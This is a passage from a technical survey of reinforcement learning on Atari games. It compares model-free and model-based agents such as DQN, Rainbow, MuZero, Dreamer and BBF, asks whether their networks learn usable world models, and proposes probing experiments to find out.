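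DQN's training also makes planning less necessary. DRC faced 900,000 different levels, whereas each DQN network learns one game whose layout is largely fixed. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house with a fixed coordinate system, it memorised the shortest paths even though it had memory it could have used to navigate more generally. It reached every goal in that house but none in new ones.

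Recurrent Atari agents such as R2D2 and Agent57 don't have DQN's memory limit, but the plain LSTM's results on Sokoban suggest that memory alone may not be enough for an agent to learn to plan. The DRC agents that Guez and colleagues trained on Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man are more promising, because their memory keeps the layout of the screen. Researchers could probe these agents' activations for the ball's future path in Breakout or the player's future route in Ms. Pac-Man, then change those activations and see whether the agent plays differently.

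## What does an explicit learned model add?

Some Atari agents have a component designed to predict what happens next. Comparing them with model-free agents on the same games shows how much this component helps and suggests what DQN may lack. The benefit depends on how an agent uses its predictions.

### How SimPLe, MuZero and Dreamer use their models

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), which trains its policy almost entirely on play generated by a learned model. The model is a network that takes four frames and an action, and predicts the next frame and the reward. Errors build up as the model works from its own predictions, so each stretch of generated play starts from a stored state of the real game and usually lasts only 50 steps. SimPLe then plays the real game with the new policy and trains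 the model further on the new frames. It runs this cycle 15 times. When it plays the real game, the policy chooses moves from the screen without using the model.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which uses its learned model to look ahead before every move. One part of its network turns recent frames into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the expected reward. A third part estimates the policy and the value from any hidden state. In Atari, MuZero runs 50 simulations of possible futures per move. Training makes its predicted rewards match the observed ones, and its predicted values and policies match the improved estimates from the search. Training doesn't require the hidden state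 to reproduce the screen or to correspond to the game's true state. The model can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or policies, which is a practical application of value equivalence.

Like SimPLe, the Dreamer agents learn inside their model, but from compressed representations instead of generated images. DreamerV2 adapted the original Dreamer to Atari, and DreamerV3 uses the same settings in many kinds of environment (*MuDreamer*, 2024). In DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an encoder compresses each frame and a recurrent network predicts the next compressed frame from earlier ones and the actions taken. The model also learns to rebuild the frame and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The policy learns from predicted sequences of 16 steps that start from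 stored real states. Dreamer is model-based, but during play its policy chooses each action directly, without planning ahead.

MuZero plans at decision time, but on Atari this planning adds little once the agent is trained. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a fully trained MuZero more simulations per move, its scores rose slightly and levelled off at about 100 simulations. It also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy network without any search. More search helped far more in Go. The researchers suggest that the Atari models were less accurate than the Go model, and that by the end of training the policy network had already learned most of what search could add.

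Search made a larger difference during training. In one experiment on Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers trained MuZero's network with R2D2's model-free Q-learning objective and no search. This version matched R2D2's results, but it learned much more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. A better network therefore can't explain MuZero's advantage on that game. The experiment removed the model and the search together, though, so it can't separate their effects.

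On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the frame-reconstruction objective or the reward and value objectives from shaping Dreamer's representations. Performance depended mostly on the frame-reconstruction objective. MuZero plays well without that objective, so an agent can play well whether or not its model learns to reconstruct frames.

Agents with explicit models scored higher than model-free agents for a time when trained on large amounts of data. MuZero's median human-normalised score was 2,041% after 20 billion frames, compared with 1,921% for R2D2 after 37.5 billion. A version of MuZero that re-ran its search on old games to get fresh training targets reached 731% with 200 million frames, compared with 431% for the best earlier model-free agent in the comparison. Three years later, the model-free agent MEME reached 848% with the same number of frames. Hafner and colleagues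 report that DreamerV3 also outperformed MuZero at 200 million frames, using a fraction of the computation.

### Atari in 100,000 steps

Researchers hoped that models would help most when an agent has little experience, because an agent that can generate its own practice games should need fewer real ones. Kaiser and colleagues therefore limited agents to about 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, a benchmark that became known as Atari 100k. At four frames per step, this is a little under two hours of play, about as much practice as the human tester had. They chose games in which SimPLe or Rainbow scored better than random play within that limit, so the benchmark leaves out games where an agent may need much longer to find its first reward.

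SimPLe trained on about 15 million generated steps per game, roughly 150 for every real step. It beat random play in every game except Bank Heist. Rainbow needed at least twice as many real steps to match it on more than half the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway. SimPLe's advantage over model-free PPO disappeared by 500,000 steps, and its final scores were generally below those of the best model-free agents.

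But Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow to do well at a million steps, not at 100,000. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides retuned it for the shorter test with a few simple changes. They trained it on a batch of records after every step instead of every fourth, and started training after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. They also had each target add up the actual rewards from the next 20 steps, instead of three, before relying on an estimated value.

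The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It did better on 17 of the 26 games, although it trained on only 3.2 million replayed records. The comparison used the scores from SimPLe's first preprint. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe and reported an even split of 13 games each. SimPLe's early lead over Rainbow therefore came mostly from how researchers had tuned Rainbow, and the later scores don't clearly favour either approach.

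### Replay as a model with gaps

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected this outcome because they regard the replay memory as a limited kind of model. Suppose a Catch agent once pressed "left" with the paddle in column 10, and its memory holds the result. Given the same state and action, a perfect model would predict the same next state and reward, so training on its prediction would change the network exactly as training on the record would. An imperfect model would sometimes predict the wrong next state. A model used only to repeat experiences the agent has already had therefore can't improve on the records.

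A learned model can also predict the results of actions the agent hasn't tried, including in states it hasn't visited. The replay memory contains only what the agent has experienced. SimPLe uses its model this way, because its policy can choose new actions during the 50 generated steps and so reach situations that aren't in the memory. The equivalence between replay and a perfect model doesn't cover this use, so SimPLe might have gained something from it. Judging by the scores, any gain seems to have been small or cancelled out by prediction errors.

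Van Hasselt and colleagues also show that training on a model's predictions can make value estimates grow without limit. Their example has two states and no rewards, so both states have a true value of zero. The agent estimates state 1 as w and state 2 as 2w, and learns by adjusting w. Suppose w is 1 and each state is equally likely to lead to either state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average target is 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485. Updating state 1 moves its estimate up from 1 toward this target, which raises w, while updating state 2 moves its estimate down from 2, which lowers w about twice as strongly. As a result, w shrinks to zero if the agent trains equally on both states, but keeps growing if it trains only on state 1.

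In a replay memory of complete episodes, nearly every state that appears as a next state also starts another record, so replay can correct its value. A learned model can predict next states that never appear as starting points, and their values are then never corrected. The proof that replay is stable covers only linear value estimates for a fixed policy, with records sampled uniformly. It doesn't cover DQN's network or Rainbow's prioritised replay.

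Van Hasselt and colleagues expect models to be more useful for choosing the next action. The current screen rarely matches a stored one exactly, so replay helps little with this choice. In a small four-room maze, an agent learned faster when it searched further ahead in its model before each move. If the model wrongly predicts a shortcut, the agent tries it, finds that it doesn't exist and can correct the model.

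They use "planning" for any extra computation that improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without new data, so by their definition DQN plans whenever it trains on stored transitions. This isn't decision-time planning, because DQN doesn't consult those transitions while choosing a move. The replay memory that holds them is outside DQN's network, so training on them doesn't show that the network contains transition information.

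### Learning to predict without using the predictions to act

Some agents learn to predict next states but never use the predictions to generate practice games or compare actions. Their developers call them model-free, but they fall between model-free and model-based agents.

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) introduced one such method, SPR, which adds a prediction task to Rainbow. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how it works. An encoder f turns the current screens s into a representation z, and a small network h predicts how the representation will change after each action a:

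$$\hat z_t=f(s_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+k+1}=h(\hat z_{t+k},a_{t+k})$$

Suppose a Pong agent moved up twice. SPR starts from the representation of the first screen and predicts the representations after one and two upward moves. A second encoder processes the screens that actually followed, and training brings the predictions closer to its outputs. SPR doesn't predict pixels. The agent chooses actions from Q-values, as Rainbow does, without using the transition model h.

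SPR had the best results on Atari 100k at the time. It also trained on slightly altered copies of the screen images (data augmentation). SPR still beat the previous best method with either the prediction task or the augmentation removed, so prediction wasn't the only source of its advantage.

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, took this approach further with an agent called BBF. It replaces DQN's three convolutional layers with a 15-layer network, and each layer is four times as wide as in the standard version. It makes eight updates for every step of play, compared with DQN's one for every four steps. To avoid fitting its early experience too closely, BBF regularly resets the last layers of its network to random values and moves the convolutional layers halfway toward random ones. Simply enlarging the network of SR-SPR, the agent BBF builds on, made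 that agent's performance collapse.

BBF's interquartile mean was above 100% of the human reference on the 26 games. This measure averages the middle half of all runs, so a few extreme scores can't dominate it. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn from little data, had also passed 100%. Neither agent reached the human level on every game. The agents needed very different amounts of computing:

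| Agent | Use of its predictions | Hardware and time per run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | Shape the network's representations | Half a GPU for 10 hours | 5 |
| SR-SPR | Shape the network's representations | A quarter of a GPU for 24 hours | 6 |
| EfficientZero | Search before each move | Four GPUs and about 512 processor cores for 8.5 hours | 34 |
| IRIS | Generate practice for the policy | Half a GPU for a week | 84 |

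BBF scored about twice as high as SR-SPR, which is SPR with periodic resets. A version of BBF that used less compute, making only two updates per step, outscored IRIS and DreamerV3 after 50,000 steps, half the usual limit. Its tests also included sticky actions, unlike those of the other two agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, still listed BBF as the best agent on the benchmark.

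BBF also did well beyond the 26 games its developers had tuned it on. On 55 games with sticky actions, BBF roughly matched DQN after two hours of play, while DQN had 500 times as much data. BBF didn't generate simulated games to practice on or plan ahead, so an agent can learn Atari games quickly without an explicit model like SimPLe's.

BBF's performance fell substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed the prediction task. They also point out that EfficientZero has a very similar task, so both agents that passed the human level learned to predict their own representations. However, *Reinforcement Learning* ranks the task sixth in importance among BBF's components, behind others such as the larger network, the extra updates and the resets.

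*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, an agent based on the idea that learning a model helps mainly through the representation the agent acquires. MR.Q represents each state-action pair as a list of numbers, trained so that weighted sums of them predict the reward, the next state's representation and whether the episode ends. Separate networks then learn Q-values and a policy from these representations. As *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, MR.Q never plans or generates sequences for training. Using the same settings across 118 environments, including Atari games, it did about as well as both specialised and general agents. It had fewer network weights than the general model-based agents and ran considerably faster.

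Fujimoto and colleagues justify the design with a result about linear value estimates for a fixed policy. Suppose the representation is a single number x that halves at every step, each step gives a reward of 2x, and the discount factor is 0.9. A model-based learner learns these two rules and adds up the discounted rewards they predict. Starting from x = 1, the sum is 2 + 0.9 + 0.405 and so on, or about 3.64. A model-free learner instead solves w = 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × w for the weight w, which also gives about 3.64. The two methods always agree in the linear case, and their values are accurate if the representation predicts rewards and next representations well.

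The example also shows why we can't infer from accurate values that a learner has a model. A game that gave a reward of 3.64x at once and then nothing would produce the same weight. The model-free learner stores only that weight, so it can't distinguish the two games, whereas the model-based learner stores separate numbers for the reward and the halving.

### What the prediction tasks imply about DQN

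DQN has no objective like those of SPR or MR.Q. SPR's training penalises a representation if the next one can't be predicted from it and the action. DQN is trained only to estimate Q-values, so its network will represent the consequences of actions only if doing so improves those estimates, or by accident.

BBF performs worse without its prediction task, which suggests that 100,000 steps of learning Q-values alone do not produce everything useful that prediction does. This fits the results of Anand and colleagues, whose probes recovered more state information from a network trained to predict frames than from PPO networks trained on reward.

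But DQN trains for 50 million steps, and a prediction task may only help a network learn sooner what it would eventually have learned from rewards, because it provides a detailed training signal at every step, even when the agent earns no points. The evidence for a benefit is also mixed. Schwarzer and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2022), who argue that tasks of this kind don't improve learning from pixels, but BBF's results seem to contradict this.

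The benefit also doesn't have to come from transition information. SPR's predictor h is a separate network, so the encoder might only need to represent the present accurately enough for h to predict the next step. Better information about the ball's current position and speed would improve the Q-values even if they didn't depend on any forecast. Researchers could test this by training BBF with and without the prediction task and probing both networks for the effects of actions, using the same baselines as in the test proposed for DQN. Probing a plain DQN at 100,000 steps and again at 50 million would show whether training on reward eventually closes any gap.

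### Strong agents with unreliable models

An explicit model can also be much worse than its agent's scores suggest. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3, DIAMOND and three other model-based agents on Pong with the usual limit of 100,000 steps. They then froze each agent's model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

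| Agent | Score after normal training | Score of a new policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the agents beat the computer opponent easily, but no new policy trained using their models did so. The results come from one training run per agent, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. On the full set of 26 games, the new policies did worse than the original agents on 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. This larger test excluded DIAMOND because of the computation required.

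When Lu and colleagues let an independent PPO player choose actions inside the models, they saw balls disappear, reverse direction for no reason or bounce incorrectly off the paddle. In STORM's model, the paddle sometimes failed to respond to the action. The generated games looked consistent when each agent's own policy chose the actions, so the models were apparently accurate mainly in situations their own agents tended to reach.

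This may be enough for normal training, in which the agent keeps playing the real game and correcting its model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model mostly supplies variations on the agent's recent experience, which would make this kind of learning resemble model-free learning from replay. They tested the idea by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. Performance fell for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, fell less for TWISTER, and didn't fall for Simulus. STORM's results showed no clear trend. Constant correction therefore explains only part of the difference.

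Another cause is that the ball occupies very few pixels, so a model can reproduce most of the screen while getting the ball wrong. Lu and colleagues retrained the models on a fixed set of recorded play, with an extra penalty for errors around the ball. New policies trained on these models' images improved by 5.8 to 12 points in four of the five cases, but the best still averaged −1. Kaiser and colleagues had tried to solve the same problem in SimPLe by ignoring small pixel errors, so that large areas of background wouldn't dominate the training.

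Zhang's probes had recovered the ball's position in Pong almost perfectly from another copy of DIAMOND. Evidently, a network can encode the ball's position accurately without reliably predicting where it will go under a new policy. If agents can score close to 21 with models this unreliable, a high score from DQN is even weaker evidence that its network contains an accurate model.

### Do explicit models help when the game changes?

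A model could help an agent adapt to an altered game. If the goal changes but the dynamics don't, the agent could keep its model and use it to train a new policy. If the dynamics change, it could correct the model with a little new experience and then train on simulated play. Van Hasselt and colleagues list this kind of transfer among the main reasons to build models.

Neither advantage applies to a zero-shot test of Dreamer, because its policy acts without looking ahead. If recolouring the paddle causes the encoder to encode the screen incorrectly, Dreamer could fail just as DQN does. MuZero does look ahead, but a similar error would start its search from the wrong state. Even with a correct encoding, the search would rely on a model learned from the original game.

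A model's usefulness also depends on what it has learned to represent. Suppose a new version of Freeway gives points only for crossing behind a red car. The cars' colours don't affect the score in the original game, so MuZero's model may have discarded them. Dreamer's model is trained to reconstruct the whole frame, so it is more likely to have kept them.

Lu and colleagues' experiment is an easier test than any of these changes, because the new policies had to play the same game for the same rewards. The models mostly failed it, so training a policy in them for a different goal would probably work poorly without further training in the real game.

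On Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels, DreamerV3 did better than Rainbow within 50 million frames and about as well as PPG, which is also model-free. PPG's developers had tuned it for these games, while DreamerV3 used the same settings as in its other tests, which counts in DreamerV3's favour. The schema network's success on altered versions of Breakout is weak evidence about agents that learn their models from pixels, because it didn't have to find the objects itself.

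The six agents that Delfosse and colleagues compared with people on altered Atari games were all model-free. For a fair comparison, researchers would train DreamerV3 and BBF on ordinary Pong until they play equally well, then freeze the opponent's paddle after each of its returns. The agents' scores before any further training would show whether either policy still works. Researchers could then give both agents the same few thousand steps of the altered game, and let DreamerV3's policy practise only inside its updated model. If DreamerV3 recovered sooner than BBF, its model would have helped it adapt.
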